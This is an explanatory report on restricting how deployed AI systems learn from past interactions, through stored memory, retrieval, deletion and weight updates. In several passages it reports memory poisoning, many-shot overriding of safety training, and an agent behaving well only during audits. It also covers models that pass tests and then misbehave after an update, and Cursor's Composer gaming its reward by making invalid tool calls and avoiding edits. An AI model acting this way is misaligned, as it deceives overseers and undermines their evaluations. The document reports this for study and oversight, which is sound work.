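# Can AI systems be stopped from learning from their past interactions?

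## What the restrictions forbid and why they are proposed

A learning restriction is a rule that forbids or limits the reuse of past interactions by an AI system already in service. Reuse can mean that the system keeps notes on earlier conversations or searches old records, or that its developer trains it further on what users wrote. Legislators, regulators and business customers have written such rules, which differ a good deal in the forms of reuse they cover.

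Suppose a phone company's customer-service agent is a language model that can answer questions and change settings in the company's account system. On Monday, a customer writes that her new SIM card will not activate. After two standard fixes fail, the agent finds and corrects an outdated address on her account, and the card works. On Tuesday, a different customer reports the same fault. Checking the address first would save time, but disclosing where Monday's customer lives would be a serious failure. What may the agent carry over from Monday's conversation, and in what form?

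The model at the centre of the agent consists of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Developers normally fix the weights before release, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praise or complaints during a chat do not change them. A model whose weights do not change after release is called a frozen model. On its own, it would treat a customer who returned on Tuesday as if Monday's conversation had never happened. The details from Monday's conversation affected the answers that day because they were in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. That text disappears when the conversation ends unless something saves it.

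Something from a conversation usually remains after it ends. The company keeps an interaction log of what customers wrote and what the agent said and did. The agent may also write stored memory, which consists of notes or summaries kept outside the model for later use, such as "SIM will not activate: check address". In retrieval, software searches a store of text and places what it finds in the context window. All of this works with a frozen model, but continual fine-tuning requires changing the weights. The company repeatedly adjusts them using data from the agent's own use, including Monday's conversation.

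*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* similarly distinguishes systems that do not adapt, systems that adapt within a session, systems that add a store that outlasts the session, and systems that change their own parameters. One system can combine several of these methods. Commercial products use an external store far more often than they change parameters. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes persistent memory as a standard component of agents in production, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes current language models as largely static because training on new tasks tends to damage performance on old ones. A rule that mentions only training would therefore miss most of what deployed agents now retain between sessions.

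### Four things a rule can forbid

A rule can intervene at four points between Monday's conversation and Tuesday's.

1. Collecting the interaction. The agent reads the messages and replies, but the company may not record them.
2. Keeping it. The company may record the conversation for as long as it needs to serve the request, and must then delete it.
3. Giving it back to the model. The company may hold the log for billing disputes or audits, but no software may place its contents in a later context window.
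4. Changing the weights with it. The company may store and retrieve the conversation, but may not train on it.

A company can obey one of these prohibitions while doing what another forbids. If it promises never to train on conversations, it can still let its agent keep notes on every customer for years. Under a deletion rule, it could fine-tune the model on a log before erasing it. The effect of a rule also depends on whether it covers derived data, meaning anything computed from an interaction, such as a summary, a search index entry, a rating or a changed weight. If the rule covers only "conversations", the note about the address may survive the deletion of the conversation that produced it.

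Some technical papers already call for controls split along these lines. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on writing, retention, retrieval and deletion for agent memory. *Context Scaling* (2026) proposes that operators version memories as well as models, and make memory rollbacks and model rollbacks separately auditable.

### The case for restriction

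The most familiar reason is privacy. Monday's customer supplied her address only to get a SIM card working. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find a physical therapist and later applies for disability accommodations. The agent brings the earlier request into the later task without being asked. Privacy law commonly assumes that people consent to a stated purpose and that companies collect only what the purpose requires. An agent that recombines whatever it has stored makes both assumptions harder to sustain. The harm can also occur without an attacker. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that answers one diabetic patient with details from another patient's records, even though no single memory operation has failed.

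Withdrawing permission is a weak remedy. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* quotes Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, who says there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen. Because data that was never recorded cannot leak, privacy is mainly an argument for the first two prohibitions.

A second reason is that safety testers' findings apply only to the version of the system they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that developers usually train, evaluate and release a system in separate phases, so an evaluation stays valid until the next update. Learning in service removes that separation. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification", not computing time, because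 the benchmark report, the adversarial review and any outside sign-off all refer to one specific set of model weights. The operator could repeat the tests after every change, but the slides of the *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), a talk on continual learning, describe current methods as too expensive for that.

Testing a model before the change does not solve the problem either. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that tests based only on a model's answers cannot determine whether it will stay well behaved after an update. The paper also describes models, built for this purpose, that passed standard tests and then misbehaved after a single harmless adjustment to their weights. These results show that passing such tests does not guarantee good behavior after an update, but they do not show how often ordinary updates go wrong.

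Freezing the weights preserves only part of the tested system. *Context Scaling* points out that persistent context can alter behaviour while the weights stay fixed, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that violations rose as ordinary, harmless memory accumulated. Keeping the running system the same as the tested one therefore requires the third prohibition as well as the fourth.

Security is another argument for the third prohibition. An attacker who slips a false instruction into a conversation can normally mislead the agent only until the conversation ends. Security specialists call it memory poisoning when the agent saves the instruction, because the effect then lasts. For example, someone posing as a customer might write that the company now grants refunds without checks, and the agent might save this and act on it the next day with another customer. Ray Canzanese of the security firm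 Netskope, in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, calls customer-service agents "especially vulnerable" because they process so much material from outside. The same article reports that researchers have so far demonstrated the technique more than criminals have. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that static written warnings in the agent's instructions were insufficient protection. The weights need protection too. Transformer notes that hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist if every piece of user feedback altered its weights.

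### DeChant's risks of remembering

The arguments so far concern what users put into a system, but Chad DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, is concerned with an agent's record of its own conduct. His paper *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) borrows the term "episodic memory" from psychology, where it means memory of particular events one took part in, rather than of general facts. He applies the term to software in a functional sense, to mean a usable record of what the agent did or witnessed, when and where. He lists four risks of such memory.

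The first concern is that memory could help an agent deceive people. An agent can deny everything without any memory, but to keep up a deception over many steps, it must track what it has done and what it has told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. He calls the scratchpad a crude form of memory, but the result is weak evidence for a claim about agents that remember months of activity.

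The next risk is that the agent will remember things the user would rather it forgot. DeChant argues that others besides the company running the agent could misuse these memories. One member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on another, and a government could demand them as evidence of political organising.

The third risk, unpredictability, bears most directly on the testing argument. Nobody can know before release which events an agent will store, or easily foresee how it will use them. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbour. Asked later to bake cookies, the robot walks into the neighbour's flat, because it copied the errand without recognising that the owner had permission. He also notes that language models pick up behaviour from examples in the context window, and that several hundred well-chosen examples can override a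 model's safety training. A batch of recalled episodes could have the same effect, by accident or by design. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) has since provided experimental support for this hypothesis. Notes from harmless chores raised two models' rates of unsafe action on simulated high-stakes tasks from near zero to between 35 and 81 per cent.

Finally, memory improves a model's situational awareness, its ability to connect its general knowledge to its own circumstances. DeChant worries that an agent could learn patterns in the timing or content of safety audits and behave well only during them.

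He would allow agents to have memory, but proposes that people should be able to interpret memories, that users should be able to add and delete them, that the format should let users detach them from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. The last principle is meant to stop an agent from improving its score by altering the record of its work. The current frameworks that Liang and colleagues describe do not follow this principle, because their agents write and maintain their own notes.

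### The case against restriction

DeChant gives nearly as much space to how memory could help people oversee agents. Agents increasingly work where no person can watch every step, so their supervisors will have to rely on records. Explaining why an agent acted as it did also requires an accurate history. A government or supplier could inspect an agent's memories to see whether someone had put a civilian system to military use, and a supervisor could curate the memories to shape what the agent does next. DeChant thinks that structured memories could serve these ends better than plain activity logs. Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide some evidence that checking memories can reveal problems. A monitor that read retrieved memories before the agent replied caught at least 97 per cent of the violations that memory caused, though with many false alarms.

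This is a strong objection to a ban on keeping records. It is much weaker against a ban on giving those records back to the model, because a supervisor can read Monday's log whether or not the agent can. The phone company could keep a full history for its auditors and start the agent afresh each morning, but it could no longer steer the agent by choosing which memories to give it.

One of the benefits DeChant describes supports the case for restrictions. An agent with internet access can find almost any public fact, including facts its developer left out of the training data, but its own past is not on the internet. If the operator stores that past separately, he argues, it is the easiest kind of information to withhold from the agent.

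The objection to frozen weights comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system improves its behaviour in response to a reward signal. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) criticise the "train-then-fix" approach of training a system, freezing it, and retraining it once performance has dropped too far. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, where the system cannot reach the best possible behaviour with its capacity and resources, but a reward signal remains available after release. For the phone company, the signal might be whether the customer has to write again.

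The argument depends on a definition from earlier work by Abel and colleagues. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and a learning rule takes the history so far and returns a probability distribution over all the policies the agent can represent. An agent stops learning when it settles on one policy for all future interactions. A problem is a continual learning problem if the best agents for it never stop learning. A program that has solved checkers can stop, since no further learning will improve its play. If no policy within practical reach is best for every history the agent may meet, an agent that keeps adjusting will do better than one that stops.

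Behdin and colleagues give four reasons why an AI agent's circumstances change. The agent's own actions change them, as when customers adapt to its answers. Outside conditions shift. The operator's goals change, perhaps from keeping conversations short to keeping customers loyal. And some situations are new, such as a handset with a fault nobody has seen before. Their clearest commercial example of continued learning is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that kept learning from the results of matching drivers to riders. The system enabled millions of additional rides a year and brought in more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. Another example is the coding tool Cursor Tab, which retrains on user responses several times a day.

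On safety, Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention", and that both outcomes carry risks. The warning about degradation is fair, since a frozen customer-service agent will go on giving last year's advice about this year's tariffs. But the evidence is mostly about performance. The Lyft and Cursor examples show commercial gains, and in a simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller fails where a learning one copes. None of these compares the harm done by a frozen system under regular review with the harm done by one that updates itself. The point about human intervention concedes a good deal, because many proponents of restriction want exactly that before each update. Behdin and colleagues object that it ties the timing and direction of change to what people already know. This is a real drawback, and its size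 depends on how fast conditions change compared with how long the tests take.

They also say their claim applies only where the reward signal exists and can be trusted, and they advise operators to keep a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. Lyft tested its system extensively before the full launch.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that only deployment reveals what customers need and which mistakes a model makes in real work, and that AI companies now waste this information. If that is right, a ban on training with interactions deprives developers of some of the most valuable data they could have, and they will have a strong commercial incentive to read the ban narrowly.

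### What "enforced in practice" means

A clear and well-justified restriction can still have no effect in practice. Whether it is enforced depends on the answers to four questions.

A company can promise not to reuse a conversation, or it can try to prevent reuse by giving the agent no access to any store where the conversation could survive.

Detection depends on whether someone other than the operator can notice that the agent used something it could only have got from Monday's interaction. A stranger's address in a reply is easy to spot, but a better first guess about a SIM card is hard to spot.

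If the operator denies the breach, a regulator or court needs evidence that rules out other explanations for what the agent did. The agent may have found the address check in a manual, or the developer may have trained the model on similar cases long before Monday. The operator usually holds most of the evidence needed to exclude these possibilities.

The company can delete a note in seconds if it knows about every copy and every summary made from it. After fine-tuning, there is no separate entry to delete, and DeChant judged in 2025 that methods for removing information from a model's weights were not yet reliable.

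## Learning through stored memory and retrieval

An AI support agent may discover while helping one customer that an outdated address can stop a SIM card from activating. That discovery can help a later customer only if software records it, stores it, retrieves it and places it in the model's context window. A rule could block any of these steps, but the later the step it blocks, the more copies of the discovery already exist.

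### The life of one memory

When Monday's customer leaves, the lesson exists only in the context window and the interaction log. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a set-up in which the software then gives the agent one extra turn and prompts it to record what would help in similar conversations. A ban on collection would apply at this stage, removing both the log and the extra turn so that the agent would have no chance to write anything.

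The agent then writes a short rule to check the address on the account when a new SIM card will not activate and the standard fixes fail. Spark, the memory service in Tablan and colleagues' set-up, stores such a rule with a title and a question that a future agent might ask. A restriction at this step could limit what a note may contain. Tablan and colleagues instructed their agents to leave out names and account numbers, so a restriction that protects only personal data would let the lesson through. Keeping names out depends on the agent following that instruction. The automatic check that the paper describes rejects a note that lacks details of the correct action, but it does not look for names.

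A company could also quarantine each new note until software has checked who authorised it and where it came from. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, recommends this step. Only 87 of those works touched on it, compared with 200 on writing to memory and 269 on retrieval.

Next, the software indexes the note. It often computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so a search for "activation failed" also finds "will not activate". A rule could let the company keep notes but forbid indexing them, so the agent's search would not return them.

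Over the following weeks, Spark may merge the note with others. When a note repeats an existing one, Spark adds it to the older note as supporting evidence. It also prunes old notes, reconciles conflicting ones and derives new notes from clusters of related ones, so the store ends up with statements that no agent wrote. A rule could forbid merging across customers or require every merged note to list its sources. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), general facts and procedures in current systems often lose their links to the episodes they came from.

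On Tuesday, the agent searches the store and the note enters its context window. The third prohibition, on giving records back to the model, applies at this step. It could be partial, for example by limiting retrieval to records from the same customer, the same kind of task or the last thirty days.

Finally, the agent acts on the note, or overlooks it and does something else. A company could require human approval before an agent changes an account because of something it retrieved. Ding and colleagues also propose that every action carry a reference to the records that justified it, so anyone who later finds a bad note can trace the actions it led to. Only 27 of the 435 works dealt with undoing such actions.

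### How much a frozen model can learn

Tablan and colleagues measured what this process can achieve when the weights never change. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which sells Spark, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They have released their data and test software, so others can check the result.

The experiments used the banking part of τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. In each of its 97 tasks, the agent talks with a simulated customer, played by another language model, and can read and change a database. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The bank's rules are spread over roughly 700 policy documents, which the agent has to search. The best published models solve about a quarter of the tasks on a single attempt.

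The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, for a total of 388 conversations in each condition. In the control condition, it could search all the policy documents but remembered nothing between attempts, so any improvement over the control came from stored experience and not from access to the documents. In the second condition, the agent found out after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and wrote its own lesson from that. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The memory store started empty, and the agent went through all the tasks once before it repeated any.

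With Mistral Large, a model that companies can run on their own computers, the results were as follows.

| Condition | Successful conversations, out of 388 | Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Document search, no memory | 25 | 13 |
| Memory, told only success or failure | 40 | 16 |
| Memory, given corrections | 66 | 32 |

The one-bit verdict raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. The gain appeared between attempts, as would be expected if the stored memory caused it. In the first round, the three versions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks. By the fourth, the agent with corrections solved 23, while the control had not improved. The control never solved 84 of the tasks. The agent solved 22 of these with corrections and 5 with verdicts. The estimated gain from verdicts is less certain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.8 to 7.2 percentage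 points.

Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, improved from 25 to 40 per cent with corrections, again about 1.6 times its baseline. Tablan and colleagues did not test it in the verdict-only condition because of the cost.

They then froze both stores and gave each model the store the other had built. Mistral Large rose from 6 to 29 per cent, well above the 17 per cent it had reached with its own notes. Sonnet 5 rose from 25 to 31 per cent using notes from a far weaker model.

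The agents met the same tasks four times, so they may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues argue otherwise because the notes describe situations, the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and a different model could use the notes. Transfer to a different model does not rule out stored answers. Both models faced the same 97 tasks, and the notes written after corrections copied the correct actions word for word, so a list of answers would have transferred too. The first-round results are also evidence against broad learning. By the end of that round, the store held lessons from nearly all the other tasks, yet success on tasks the agent had not seen before stayed close to the baseline. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to each task depending on a different rule, and they acknowledge that they did not test unfamiliar kinds of task.

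The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to handle situations that recur. Such situations make up a large part of a customer-service agent's work, and Tuesday's SIM card is one of them. However, the benchmark's feedback was always correct, while real feedback would be less reliable, and Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains in program repair. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, they gave a frozen model faulty programs to repair over twelve rounds. After each round, the system proposed a new 360-character instruction and kept it only if it passed a set of tests. An agent that never updated its instructions scored 0.775 on average. Applying accepted instructions to every task lowered the score to 0.713, while applying them only to the type of task that had produced them raised it to 0.816. Limiting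 where a memory is used can therefore improve performance as well as protect people.

A ban on weight changes would not have prevented any of this learning. Replacing the model would not remove the lessons either, since the new model could read the stored memory.

### Whether ordinary memories make an agent less safe

In a preprint, Al-Tawaha and colleagues report that violations rise as harmless memory accumulates, a finding that depends on separating the effect of memory from everything else that changes over time. They began with an email agent working through one mailbox from the energy company Enron, which held 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Privacy leaks, unauthorised promises and other violations increased over the period, but they also increased for an agent without memory, because the volume of email surged and its topics became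 more sensitive. The agent without memory consistently committed fewer violations, but the upward trend alone was weak evidence about the effect of memory.

The researchers therefore held the test messages fixed and varied only how much the agent remembered. After every 200 interactions, they took a snapshot of the memory and ran the same 40 test messages against it, without letting the agent save anything from the test. The agent answered each message twice, once with memory and once without. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

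This test covered eight memory designs, using the Enron mail and two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one set in a medical practice and the other in a university registry. On the artificial streams, designs that searched widely through old material reached memory-induced violation rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent. A design that returned only recent messages stayed between about 10 and 20 per cent however long the history grew. Rates were lower on the Enron mail, but the pattern was the same. Shuffling the order of past interactions did not remove the upward trend, so the main cause was the amount of stored content.

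These percentages overstate the danger in ordinary use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose the test messages partly because at least one design had already failed on them, although a random selection showed the same trend at lower rates. The language model that judged the replies was also too strict. A human reviewer agreed with only 81 of the 161 cases that the model had labelled memory-induced. These errors might contribute to the trend, though Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that they raise every figure equally. In one of their examples, the model wrongly recorded that the agent had revealed a patient's details, which appeared only in the retrieved memory. A larger store could give the model more material for such mistakes.

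A second experiment avoided the problem because it needed no judge. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that run on a developer's computer and keep their memory in plain text files. They planted made-up passwords and checked whether they appeared in the agent's replies, files or activity logs. Each test included an earlier note by the agent describing a routine that could expose a password. With no other memories, none of the seven combinations of model and platform exposed a password. After the researchers added 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, harmless developer notes, the agents exposed passwords in 10 to 35 per cent of the 20 tests.

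The risky note stayed the same and only the harmless material around it grew, so a reviewer who approved each memory separately could miss the danger. The results support limiting how much an agent may retrieve and from how far back, in addition to setting rules about what any single note may contain.

### Control at writing and control at reading

A company can check memories before they enter the store, or check them again each time the agent requests one. *Memory, Know Your Place* (Hu, Shuai and Chien, 2026) presents PLACE, a system that does both, and measures the two controls separately.

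Controlling what is written to the store keeps it accurate. Suppose Monday's customer moves again in June. An ordinary memory system may keep both addresses as if both were current. PLACE starts from a trusted description of the event, such as "this customer's address is now X", and works out what the store should contain. It makes the change, then reads the store back to confirm that it took effect.

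Control at reading decides which records may influence an answer. Let R be the records in the store, q the current question and τ a trusted interpretation of that question. The model receives only

Q = { m ∈ R : E(m, q, τ) = 1 },

the records m for which an eligibility rule E returns 1. The rule considers whom and what the question concerns, which records are in scope, and whether they are still valid. PLACE applies it before trimming the results to fit the context window, so a forbidden record cannot get in by being the closest match. Since Q contains only records that are already in R, control at reading cannot repair a store that is wrong or incomplete.

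Hu and colleagues added PLACE to Mem0, an existing memory system, and ran it with two small language models on one scripted history of 302 turns. They tested it with each control alone, with both and with neither. To detect leaks, they built 48 pairs of histories that differed only in material irrelevant to the question. If the answer changed between the two histories, ineligible material had influenced it.

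| Larger model | Accuracy of the store | Pairs with a leak | Fully correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 0.49 | 2 of 28 | 0% |
| Writing only | 1.00 | 6 of 48 | 42% |
| Reading only | 0.49 | 0 of 28 | 0% |
| Both | 1.00 | 0 of 48 | 67% |

Some rows have only 28 pairs because Hu and colleagues left out cases where the store was wrong. A fully correct result required an accurate store, the right records, no forbidden records and a correct answer. The smaller model showed the same pattern and reached 63 per cent with both controls.

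In a separate test with the larger model, applying controls only when records were written to memory raised the share of questions in which ineligible records reached the model from 29 to 42 per cent, possibly because the improved store held more usable records that could be exposed. Adding controls when records were read cut the share to zero while keeping all the records the questions needed. However, this addition lowered answer accuracy from 0.79 to 0.71 on the larger model and raised it slightly on the smaller one.

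The main unsolved problem is that PLACE relies on correct descriptions of every event and question, which Hu and colleagues supplied. In a real service, software would have to work out from "I'm at my sister's for now" whether the customer has changed her address, and every mistake would pass through both controls. The evidence also comes from a single scripted history, and zero leaks in 48 pairs would not be surprising even if the true leak rate were a few per cent. An eligibility rule does not settle what to do with merged lessons. Unlike an address, which belongs to one customer, a lesson such as "check the address first" may come from forty, and somebody still has to decide whose conversations it may be used in.

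If a company enforces the limit by filtering records when the agent reads them, switching off the filter makes every stored record available again. Never writing the records avoids this problem, since there is nothing to retrieve. A contract for zero data retention takes this approach to its limit by requiring the provider to keep no inputs or outputs after serving a request.

### Why switching memory off is not deletion

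A switch labelled "memory" could stop the agent from writing new notes, stop it from reading old ones, or delete the old ones. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes hard deletion, which permanently removes a record, from expiration, which deactivates it after a set period, and suppression, which keeps it but makes it harder to retrieve. If a customer turns memory off and the agent no longer recognises her, she cannot tell which of these has happened. If the company only suppressed her records, it could restore them by reversing the setting.

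Correcting a record does not necessarily delete it either. Some memory systems are designed to keep an old fact and mark the date it stopped being true. After Monday's customer gave the company her new address, such a system would still hold the old one.

Even real deletion may remove only the original record. Ding and colleagues argue that it must also remove summaries, embeddings, saved prompts and all other records derived from the original. Each of these can remain after the original is deleted, for a different reason.

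A summary may contain a person's information without naming her. Al-Tawaha and colleagues give the example of two authorised emails about severance pay, one offering an employee £15,000 and the other offering a colleague £25,000. The memory system combined them into a range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee that she would receive £20,000. Deleting the first email would leave the £15,000 in the summary. Similarly, if a company deletes a note from one database but not from a search index in another, the index entry remains. Caches store text, or the model's internal calculations on it, so that the system doesn't have to process the text again. These calculations are hard to inspect and hard to edit one fact at a time. Files that an agent writes for its own use may also be outside the memory system. Al-Tawaha and colleagues searched files and activity logs for passwords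 they had planted, because an agent can leave a secret out of its reply and still write it elsewhere.

### A deletion request that misses two copies

Suppose Monday's customer asks the phone company to delete everything about her SIM card problem, when her conversation is already stored in five places. An employee searches for her customer number, deletes what comes up, and confirms that the request is complete.

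| Item | What it contains | Deleted? |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction log | The full conversation | Yes |
| Memory note | Her customer number, her old address in Mill Lane and the fix | Yes |
| Index entry | An embedding of that note | Yes, together with the note |
| Merged summary | "SIM cards often fail for people who have left Mill Lane; check the address" | No |
| Troubleshooting file | A checklist written by the agent, with her name and both addresses as the example | No |

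The search missed the summary because the merging step had dropped her customer number. It missed the file because the agent had saved it under her name instead of her number, in a working folder that the memory service does not cover. The following week, the agent opens the checklist to help another customer, which puts her old and new addresses in its context window. If it then copies the example into a note about that conversation, her address is back in the memory store, with a creation date later than the deletion.

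To do better, the company needs to keep a list of what it made from each note and check that list before deleting the note, because deleting the note first may destroy the only link to the copies. It could then erase the example from the checklist and rebuild the summary from the other customers' notes. Most memory systems could not do this reliably because, as Ding and colleagues observe, they explicitly store a record's content but not its origin or the decisions it influenced.

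The customer would also struggle to prove that anything remained. A search for her number now correctly returns nothing, but this wrongly suggests that nothing else about her is stored. A search for "Mill Lane" would find both copies but miss a summary that referred to "the estate by the canal".

The rebuilt summary may still include advice for agents to check the address, because other customers had the same fault. Whether the company is allowed to keep that advice depends on how the rule treats derived data.

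## Learning through changes to the model's weights

Training on a conversation changes the model's weights slightly, and the new weights affect every answer the model gives, including answers to people who had no part in the conversation. The weights contain no record of the conversation that anyone could look up. The phone company can search its memory store for Monday's customer, but searching the weight file for her name would find nothing, even if the model could still output her address.

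### What one update does

Nearly all training repeats the same step:

w′ = w − η ∇L(w; D)

Here w is the current weights, a list that may hold billions of numbers, and w′ is the weights after the step. D is a batch of data, in this case a set of past interactions. The loss L is a single number that measures how badly the model does on that batch. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, so subtracting the gradient moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The step size η sets how far they move. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.001, the new weight is 0.498.

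What the model learns depends on how the company defines the loss. The company could make the loss low when the model assigns a high probability to the words of Monday's transcript. Repeated training steps would then make the model more likely to write that text, including the customer's address. Or the company could score the agent's conduct as 1 if the customer did not have to write again and 0 if she did, and train the model to favour replies that score well. Her messages would then serve only as context for the agent's replies. But if a successful reply repeated her address, training would also make the model more likely to repeat it.

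A batch usually contains many interactions, and the gradient averages over all of them. The final weights file does not record which conversation changed which weight.

### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described its training on user interactions in some detail. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with two colleagues, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

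0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p exceeds 25 per cent. Training on this reward therefore teaches the model to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that.

To raise the average reward J, the software estimates its gradient:

∇J(w) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, w) · R(s, a) ]

In this formula, s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, R is the reward, and E is an average over suggestions the model made. Setting L = −J turns this into the update step above. Because the formula includes s, this kind of training requires the code that was in front of the user as well as a record of clicks. If a company is allowed to keep ratings but must delete what they refer to, it can't run this update afterwards.

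A company that has to delete interactions can still train on them first. Cursor's estimate of how to improve its model is valid only for suggestions from the current version, so after each update it has to release the new version and collect fresh data. Jain says one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, on a service that handled over 400 million requests a day. Even a one-day deletion deadline would leave time to train on every interaction. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

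By March 2026, Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle.

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from those interactions.
2. Software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
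4. Engineers run the new version through test suites, including the company's own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. If an outside evaluator took a week to test one version, Cursor could release about 33 more before the evaluator finished.

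Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares users who receive different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor argues for the method on the grounds that developers can simulate a computer for training much more easily than they can simulate the person using it.

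The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing better work. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. This meant that invalid calls were never penalized, but failed attempts with valid calls were. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

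In the other case, which was harder to spot, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid lowering its score by not writing code. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulation, because people who want their work done complain, and each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. This is true only if the complaint affects the reward. In the case of the broken calls, the software discarded the examples that would have recorded the failure.

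### Four ways to change the weights

Cursor's loop is one of several ways to train on interactions. They differ in how quickly they act and in whose answers they change.

| Form | Time between changes | Whose answers change | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model on old logs | Months | Everyone who uses the next model | Established technique; each provider's terms decide whether it uses customer logs |
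| Frequent updates to one shared model | Hours | Everyone who uses the service | In commercial use at Cursor |
| Separate weights for each user or firm | Days or weeks | That user or firm | In commercial use for firms |
| Weight changes during a session | Seconds or minutes | The person in that session | Research |

Developers can train a new model on a deployed model's conversations without special infrastructure, while the deployed model stays frozen. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. A static dataset can include customer logs, so this description doesn't establish how many providers train on them.

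Frequent updates to a shared model require close links between the product, the data pipeline and the training system, but the method is spreading beyond Cursor. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version of the method for RLinf's own reinforcement-learning software, with improved weights returned to the live service in real time. The paper suggests starting with users who opt in to trials of new models. A company can also use the method on a model it did not build. Cursor says that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had released openly, so a rule that applied only to the original developer would not cover the company doing the training.

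Separate weights for each customer are often small add-ons called adapters. Suppose one part of the model is a grid of weights, W, with m rows and n columns. The company leaves W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns, and the model computes with W + BA. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 16, W contains about 16.8 million weights and the adapter about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. One copy of the base model can serve thousands of customers, and the company can withdraw one customer's adapter without changing the others. *In-Cell Learning* notes that Apple already serves a frozen base model with swappable adapters. This shows that the arrangement works in a product, but not that the adapters learn from users.

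Companies also sell training on a firm's own interactions. In May 2026, Infobae reported on Trajectory, a start-up that adapts open models to each client and periodically retrains them on failures from daily use. One early client, Decagon, makes customer-service agents. Trajectory's system trains on conversations that the agent had to hand over to a person, so Monday's SIM card conversation would be typical material if the agent had handed it over. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) describes a similar service on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Customers can use reinforcement learning to adapt supported models to their organisation's data, and Foundry supplies the computing. Neither article specifies whether the result is an add-on or a complete copy of the model, and both describe learning for a firm rather than an individual.

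If a model's weights changed during a conversation, it could learn from a customer before the conversation ended. Each session would need its own temporary weights, and the company would have to decide whether to discard them at the end. If it kept them, they would carry information into later conversations, much as a stored note does. Trajectory's founders describe near-instant updates as their final aim, and Infobae mentions specialists who think weekly updates do not count as continual learning. Cursor Tab's rounds of 1.5 to 2 hours are still far from learning within a conversation.

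### Checking that a model has stayed frozen

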